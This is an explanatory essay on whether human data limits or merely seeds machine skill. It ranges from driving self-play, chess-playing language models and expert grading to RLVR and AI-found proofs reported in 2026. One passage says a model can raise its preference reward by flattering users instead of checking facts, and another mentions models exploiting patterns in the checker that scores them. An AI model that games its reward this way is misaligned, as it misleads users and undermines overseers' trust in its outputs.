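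*SPACeR* (2025) had already combined self-play with a model of human driving, SMART, by rewarding the policy for behaving as SMART predicts people would. The paper describes this as the first self-play method to compete with the best imitation policies. But according to Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART was trained on all 500,000 Waymo scenes, 2,500 times as much human driving as their own clone used. They also say SMART was so slow to run that *SPACeR* was limited to a billion steps of practice, compared with their 20 billion.

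### What people still supply

When a system is described as using no human data, this usually means only that it did not copy human actions. Gigaflow trained on maps that people had designed for CARLA. Gigapixel used 335,000 recorded scenes from nuPlan, and its pedestrians and cyclists replayed the movements of real ones. *DriveZero* started its training runs from 922,703 recorded scenes and set destinations based on where the human driver went next. It also used vision models trained on huge collections of photographs.

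When Cornelisse and colleagues let their policy practise in only ten recorded scenes, it caused collisions in 14% of test runs, even with the 30 minutes of human driving. With 50,000 scenes, the rate was 0.7%. Most of the human contribution therefore came from another 125 hours of recordings, which supplied the roads, starting positions and destinations.

People also write the rewards and decide what counts as good driving in a test, and their decisions conflict. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another car, while nuPlan's score doesn't include red-light violations. In a side experiment, the Xiaomi team added a penalty for running red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the car's score fell in all six nuPlan tests.

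## What does human writing give a language model?

A driving policy can get most of its skill from practice in a simulator, because software can calculate how cars interact. Court cases and chemistry lectures are harder to simulate, so language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in text written mostly by people.

### How prediction turns into skill

Suppose a web page contains the line "417 × 23 = 9591". A model that can predict only that the answer has four digits can at best spread its probability evenly over 9,000 numbers, for a score of about −9.1, the natural logarithm of 1/9,000. A model that computes the product can put nearly all its probability on 9591 and score close to zero, which is the best possible. Training strengthens whatever makes such answers more probable, even though nobody labelled the page as an arithmetic lesson.

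A model could also raise its score by memorising the answers, but there are 81,000 ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit number, and most of them probably never appear in the training text. A method of multiplying takes up less of the network and also works on new problems. Similarly, a model can better predict the diagnosis at the end of a medical case report, or the output printed below a computer program, if it can work it out from the preceding text.

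As in chess, though, the best predictor reproduces common errors in the proportions in which people make them.

### A chessboard inside the network

Chess games are a convenient test because they can be recorded as plain text, and anyone can check where the pieces should be. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter network, often called Chess-GPT, on 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network was trained only to predict the next character, without being given the board or the rules.

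After training, 99.8% of the model's moves were legal, and it won about two thirds of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which has a rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it was not just replaying old games.

Karvonen used linear probes to test whether the network kept track of the pieces. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a network, in this case which piece, if any, stands on a given square. The formula is too simple to reconstruct the position from the list of moves, so it can succeed only if the network has already worked out most of the position. In games the network had never seen, the best probes were correct for 99.6% of squares. Probes on a network with random weights were correct for 74.7%, presumably because many squares are easy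 to guess.

The network still might not have used this internal board to choose its moves, so Karvonen edited the board to test this. In each of 5,000 positions, he took a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern that represented it, leaving the written record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%, so the network was evidently using its internal board.

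It also estimated how good the players were, since that helps to predict their moves. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Karvonen then increased this estimate inside the network. The network's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

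A likely reason is that a chaotic position looks like one from a beginners' game, so the network had been predicting beginners' moves even though it could find better ones. A model trained to predict people can have more skill than its ordinary output shows.

### How well do general language models play?

Chatbots learn from text on every subject, and their chess has been uneven. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an estimated rating of around 1700 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that wrote its next move without reasoning in words. Several newer models did worse in later tests. The strongest model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, reached about 758. In *ChessArena*, Liu (2026) found that none of 13 models could beat the Maia program that imitates 1100-rated players. The older model may have benefited because its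 task, continuing a game record, was almost identical to its pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions, each with a single best move. The positions are new, so models cannot have seen the answers. When the test came out in December, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five experienced players, rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried about 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%, although their samples were slightly harder than the full set.

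In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eleven leading models from early 2026 play each other, with 40 games for every pair. Each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost if it gave four invalid answers in a row. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, 316 rating points ahead of o3 in third place, which corresponds to an expected score of about 86% against o3. The ratings are set relative to the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero, so they can't be used to compare the models' strength with people's.

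Gemini 3 Pro Preview needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game after illegal moves, while the weakest models needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the openings people write about most. But when the organisers started games from 20 popular openings, the ranking hardly changed, so the stronger models were not winning just because they knew a favourite opening.

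Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) compared language models with human chess players in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They had each model play 32 games against chess programs and matched the results to Lichess blitz ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

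With only 32 games, luck alone could shift a rating by 100 points or more. The scale may also overrate the strongest players. Bhaskar and colleagues rated their own program, Queen, at 2697, but Badanin rated it at 2354 after 200 games. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is a few hundred points too high, the model plays better than the average Lichess player, who is rated around 1500. It probably also plays better than the average player whose games are in its training text. It is still far weaker than the best of those players, who include world champions, since their games are on the web too.

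### What people do not write down

A game record lists the moves played but not those the player considered and rejected. Much other writing has similar gaps. A published proof goes straight from the assumptions to the result and may leave out weeks of failed attempts. People also skip whatever they expect the reader to know.

This creates a gap like the missing recoveries in ALVINN's recordings. When a model makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, it produces a kind of text that people seldom publish. It has few good examples of noticing the mistake and going back, because most published calculations simply continue to the next line.

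The missing steps also make prediction harder. If a page contains a problem followed by an answer that took the writer an hour, the model has to predict the answer with a small, fixed amount of computation per token. As in the experiment with invented facts, writing down the intermediate steps makes the task easier. Worked solutions, forum arguments and chess commentary contain such steps, but these kinds of writing are a small part of what people write.

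Some skill may never have been put into words. Queen combines a small language model with a network from the self-taught chess program Leela, which cannot produce text. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the language model to read piece positions and possible moves from Leela's internal signals, then trained it on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for 15,000 positions. This version was rated 1782, but when they replaced Leela's signals with a written list of the pieces, the rating fell to 514, the same rating they gave a program that lost every game. These explanations did not contain enough for a small model to learn to play, though a larger model with more commentary would surely do better.

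### Example answers and rankings

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to an exam question by writing another exam question. In 2022 OpenAI described how about 40 contractors had helped it turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This was ordinary behavioural cloning.
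2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. A second network learned to predict their preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

Ranking uses a contractor's time efficiently, because ordering nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The loss for each pair has the same form as the one T-REX used to learn from ranked demonstrations of Atari play.

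Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, less than a hundredth of the size, to those of the full GPT-3. Some 13,000 examples cannot contain much law or chemistry, so the contractors mostly showed the model which of its existing abilities to use and how.

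The result measures what contractors liked rather than what is correct. Two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. *Feeding the machine*, a news feature about the data industry, calls preferences a crude signal. A model can raise its reward by telling users they have made an excellent point, which is easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources. Hiring experts as judges did not fully solve this, because the answers often sounded more expert without becoming reliable enough to use.

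### From showing answers to defining success

AI companies responded by buying different work from more qualified people. Early data firms such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Mercor was among the first to recruit highly skilled professionals in the United States, and its competitors followed. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs now grade models' answers.

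Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes how one large firm's products developed. Surge supplied example answers and comparisons, with contractors' reasons for each choice. Its experts also wrote rubrics (scorecards) and verifiers (automatic checks) for a model's work. From 2024, demand moved towards practice environments for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps.

A lawyer's rubric for a letter of advice to a tenant might give three points for stating the right deadline and two for listing the evidence to keep, and take off five for citing a case that does not exist. A letter with the right deadline, no list and an invented case would score −2. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and another model can use it to grade thousands of letters. A practice environment also gives the model a place to work, such as a copy of an accounting program with a month of invoices and a check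 on whether the final accounts balance.

An expert's example answer is only as good as the expert can make it, but a rubric, like other human judgements, can reward work that is better than the expert's own. The rubric still covers only what the expert thought to include, and a model may get worse at anything it leaves out.

The industry is large. TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR* puts Surge's reported 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and Mercor's annualized revenue at more than $450 million. The research firm Sacra says Mercor's experts earn over $85 an hour on average and the company has paid out more than $2 million a day. If those payments are 60% to 70% of gross revenue, Mercor's sales are at least $1 billion a year. That is over twice TechCrunch's figure, so the two sources probably refer to different dates or count revenue differently.

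Two million dollars a day buys about 23,500 hours of expert work at $85 an hour. If the experts typed 40 words a minute without pausing, they would write about 21 billion words a year, or roughly 26 billion tokens. That is less than 0.5% of the text used to train Olmo 3. Paid experts cannot replace the web as a source of bulk text, which is a good reason to have them write checks that apply to many answers.

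### How much human text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public human text, and revised their estimate in 2024. The revised calculation starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

$$\frac{250 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \times 10^{12}.$$

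Epoch AI's central estimate, after allowing for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on without a significant loss of performance, but a model can usefully read the same text several times, which Epoch AI counts as multiplying the supply by up to five. Its summary, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

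The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in

$$\frac{\log 30}{\log 2.4} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}.$$

Villalobos and colleagues' fuller model gives a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is ideal for their size, which makes the models cheaper to run. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* notes that the AI Index Report for 2026 discusses the same range as "peak data". The report seems to repeat the earlier projection rather than add new evidence for it.

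The date marks when a single training run would use the whole stock if past growth continued. Models could still improve after that, because training methods have also been getting more efficient. Villalobos and colleagues cite one estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, partly because models learn more from the same data.

Developers have several ways to cope with a limited supply of text. They commonly train a model on the same text up to about four times. Research that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that repeating text and adding computer code can make up for having up to 75% less text. Companies also buy access to text. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content.

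Private messages and closed social networks might hold roughly another two quadrillion tokens. But Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Using it would also seriously violate privacy, and much of the text is probably low quality.

### Training on text that models wrote

The other option is to have models write the training text. Developers already do this on a very large scale, as with the rephrased web pages used to train Arcee's Trinity model. Machine-written text also enters training sets by accident, because some of what models write ends up on the web. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024.

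The main worry is that rare things disappear. Suppose that one page in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird. A model that has learned the proportions perfectly now writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

If the pages a language model generates leave out a rare bird, the next model cannot learn about the bird from those pages alone, and neither can later models trained only on their predecessors' output. Common subjects remain, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, now known as model collapse, in 2023.

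The result depends on throwing away the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it can prevent collapse. In their simplest mathematical case, a model's error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times the first round's error if each batch replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, the error of round $i$ has a weight of only $1/i^2$, and the total never exceeds

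$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first round's error. Developers who mix model-written text with human text are much closer to this second case. Avoiding collapse is a low standard, though, since it does not mean that the added text teaches the model anything new.

A language model can gain skill from model-written text when something reliable filters it. In each round of training, Queen wrote explanations for about 400,000 chess positions and for the positions that would follow from three promising moves. Another language model combined these into a better-informed explanation of each original position. Stockfish then checked the moves, and the next version of Queen trained on the explanations that passed. Over seven rounds, Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on Bhaskar and colleagues' scale, with one temporary fall. Stockfish also supplied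 a good move whenever all three of Queen's were mistakes, so part of the gain came directly from the engine.

The prose did not improve in the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly and described moves accurately. Queen scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, though it was grading its own explanations and may have favoured them. Queen chose sound moves in 97.1% of ordinary positions, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it described threats and patterns that were not on the board. Stockfish could reject bad moves but could not check the explanations, so false descriptions could carry over from one round of training to the next.

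## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond what people wrote?

Queen got better at chess partly because Stockfish threw out its bad moves. Many other tasks allow this sort of checking. A computer can compare an answer with the known result, run a program against tests, or check a formal proof line by line. After OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, training on such tasks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became a standard stage in building language models.

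### How a checker trains a model

1. Software gives the model a problem, such as a competition question whose answer is 204.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.
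5. The updated model goes on to the next problems.

One widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem with each other. The weight that attempt $i$ gets in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

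The reward depends only on the result, so training makes a line of reasoning more probable if it ended in the right answer, even if half of it was useless. No person has to write a solution for the model to copy, so the quality of human solutions doesn't directly limit what training can reward. However, the model that produces the attempts learned to write from human text.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the missing examples

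Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without that stage. DeepSeek instructed the model to reason before answering and rewarded it for correct answers and for following this format.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often rechecked a step or tried another method. Published mathematics has few examples of such rechecking and changes of method, but with a checker the model could practise recovering from its own mistakes, much as a driving policy does with DAgger.

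The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because the reward for correct answers didn't depend on how clearly the model wrote. DeepSeek therefore began training its next model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples.

The name DeepSeek-R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and computer code. A network that produced random tokens would almost never write a readable answer, let alone a correct one, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

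### A model that sets its own problems

People had still written the problems and answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model produce its own. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output. The model gets two of the three and has to work out the third, and a computer checks the answer by running the program.

The same model also earns reward for setting useful tasks. If $\bar s$ is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for setting it is

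$$1-\bar s \quad \text{if } \bar s > 0, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ if } \bar s = 0.$$

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for setting a task that one attempt in four solves, and nothing for a task that is impossible or that every attempt solves. As it gets better at solving, it has to set harder tasks to keep earning reward, so the difficulty rises with its skill, as in self-play.

The main version, with 7 billion parameters, gained about ten percentage points on average across tests of programming and mathematics. It slightly outperformed similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Its mathematics scores improved even though all the practice tasks were about programs. But the starting model had again learned from a large amount of human text and code, and Python, which people built, checked the model's work.

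*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that the less independent a reward is of the model, the more the measured gains depend on the starting model, the choice of tasks, and patterns the model can exploit in the checker that scores its answers.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

A model might answer more questions correctly after training because it has learned something new, or because it now does consistently what it used to do occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the share of problems solved pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts.

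If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$ chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A model that rarely solves a problem on a single try may therefore nearly always find the answer when given enough tries.

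Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after training on verifiable tasks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved a share about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

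Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance on the first to 60% and cuts the chance on the second to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the share of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for problems that a base model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such school-level problems and five of six from the AIME. Results were similar for programming, where a lucky guess is even less likely to pass a full set of tests.

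Training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. In these experiments, copying a stronger model added ability, while practice with a checker mostly made existing ability more reliable. Self-play had an effect similar to that of practice with a checker on Miłosz and colleagues' chess network, mostly promoting moves that the network had nearly chosen.

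Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. They tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

### Longer training and harder problems

Researchers at Nvidia replied within weeks with *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks, and took measures to keep its answers varied. On some tasks the trained model solved problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts the researchers allowed. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off on others. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, which may explain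 part of the disagreement. Base models have already been trained on a lot of competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning has less to add there.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues against using average pass@256 to settle the question. If the base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, and training adds four but loses ten, the total falls to 74 and hides the four gains. The researchers therefore tracked only the problems that the base model had failed to solve. Some became solvable during training, both in the set used to monitor training and in a separate benchmark.

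This is good evidence that the range can grow, although 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the base model might have solved some of the "new" problems if given a few thousand attempts.

The same paper restricted training to problems on which none of eight attempts had succeeded. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. GRPO as described above cannot learn from a group of attempts that all fail, but other methods can, by making the failed answers less probable. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight fail 85% of the time, so most of the computation that ordinary training uses on problems this hard is wasted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize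 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, to give the model some successes to learn from.

Other work has tried to stop training from losing what the base model could do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between keeping rare solutions, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. Ordinary training makes common solutions more reliable. The paper's own method gained most of its advantage by keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Repeated attempts help most on these problems, since a model gains little from retrying a problem it already gets right.

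### What it means for a model to be able to solve a problem

Part of the dispute is about how to define a model's ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's ability if the model would solve it at least once in an unlimited number of attempts. By this definition, training adds ability only if it lets the model solve some problem that the original model would never have solved.

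A language model normally gives every possible token, and therefore every possible proof, at least a tiny probability, so by the strict definition almost nothing is beyond it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts.

Suppose a base model has a one in a trillion chance of proving a theorem, and training raises this to one in ten. Under the strict definition, this counts as greater reliability, because the base model could already produce the proof. But nobody could have got the proof from the base model in practice. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would have had to write about $10^{16}$ tokens, roughly 20 times Epoch AI's central estimate for the text on the whole indexed web.

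A more useful test is what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, short training on familiar mathematics mostly helps models solve more often the problems they already solved occasionally, and longer or better-targeted training somewhat widens the range of problems they can solve. Neither side's experiments establish how far such training can take the largest models.

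A base model's limits also differ from those of the people who wrote its training text. It might have a small chance of combining known ideas in a way that nobody has thought of. If reinforcement learning makes that combination likely, the result goes beyond what any contributor wrote, even if the base model could already produce it. Open problems can test this, but competition problems can't, because someone already knows their answers.

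### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the papers covered about 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

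One of the computer-checked results is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a network of points, each of which must be given one of many colours. Every link has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point settles the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. Khot conjectured that the task becomes very hard once a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a network in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast method.

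The result matters because it sets limits on approximation. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. OpenAI's theorem implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the proof uses a completely new error-correcting code, with a strange recursive construction, instead of the codes specialists knew. A model that could only repeat published arguments would be unlikely to produce such a proof.

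### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. People had found faster methods, but the exponent was still proportional to $n$. Researchers conjectured that this was unavoidable (the Exponential Time Hypothesis) and used the conjecture to argue that many other problems were hard too.

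Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Here $o(n)$ means a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, the number of variables. If the exponent were $\sqrt n$, for example, 10,000 variables would take about $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$, though the actual improvement is different. The algorithm can also count the choices that satisfy all the conditions, which is harder than finding out whether there is one. Anthropic has a Lean proof of the result.

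Of the three cases, this one has the clearest account of what people contributed. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

Neither refutation gives programmers a faster tool yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store. The refutation still stands as a mathematical discovery, because the hypothesis was about what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

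### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by roughly $\sqrt x$ at most.

AI systems approached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, ignoring smaller factors, that is $10^{14}$, compared with $10^8$ under the hypothesis.

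On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was released as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it, and the next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

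*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. In that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. The proof needs a chain of operations called theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt X$ for a calculation about primes up to $X$, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

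This proof went beyond anything people had written, but a mathematician chose the direction, so it is evidence about what a strong expert and a model can do together. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence about what a model can do by itself.

### What the proofs took from people

All of these systems built on existing mathematics. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has 92 references, from Stephen Cook's 1971 work on the difficulty of proving theorems to research published in 2026. They include work on multidimensional arrays of numbers and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, neither of which most people would associate with true-or-false puzzles. "No human input" describes the search for the algorithm, but the model had learned its mathematics from people before the search began.

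The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also builds on human work. It derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result in OpenAI's October release, so the proof drew on recent machine work too.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. The model applied it to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. This resembles the experiment in which a model joined facts from different contributors, except that nobody had made this connection before, and the answer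 was new.

A model does not automatically record which texts it learned an idea from, so its papers may not show clearly how far their proofs depend on human work. In the messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper mentioned a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that the citations were often irrelevant.

The companies have published little about how they trained these models. Anthropic's statement about the 3-SAT result gives the date, the amount of output and the human role, but nothing about training. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs. Training on verifiable tasks very probably contributed a lot, since mathematics suits it so well, but outsiders can't separate its contribution from those of pretraining and the hours of computation spent on each problem. So the proofs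 don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or brings out ability the model already had. They show that a system built from human text and further training can produce results that the best people in a field had sought for decades without success.

There are many more such cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. Only 78 of its 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions.

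### Work that no computer can check

Failures do more harm in most professional work than in mathematics. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten problems, but this hardly matters because one correct proof settles a question for good. An employee who wrote nine poor reports for every excellent one would soon lose the job.

An even larger difference is probably that software can check a proof. A model working on a theorem can try hundreds of approaches, and Lean will reject the ones that fail. A research report has no such test, so somebody has to judge whether the question is sensible, the data is suitable and the emphasis is on the right result.

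If a model writes an acceptable report in 2% of attempts, and a judge approves all of those but also 10% of the rest, then in 1,000 attempts the judge approves 20 good reports and 98 bad ones. Only 17% of the approved reports are good, and more attempts do not improve that share. The formula for repeated attempts applies in full when the judge never approves a bad report.

The same errors would harm training, because if the judge's approval were the reward, most of the rewarded reports would be bad. Skill also doesn't transfer easily from tasks with a checker to tasks without one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that reasoning learned on verifiable tasks helps much less with general questions than with problems that have a checkable answer.

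Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is clear or explains why the theorem is true. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that people understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's Astra model what a central part of the Unique Games proof claimed, and the model pieced the answer together from statements scattered across the paper.

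## Is human data a limit on machine skill or a starting point?

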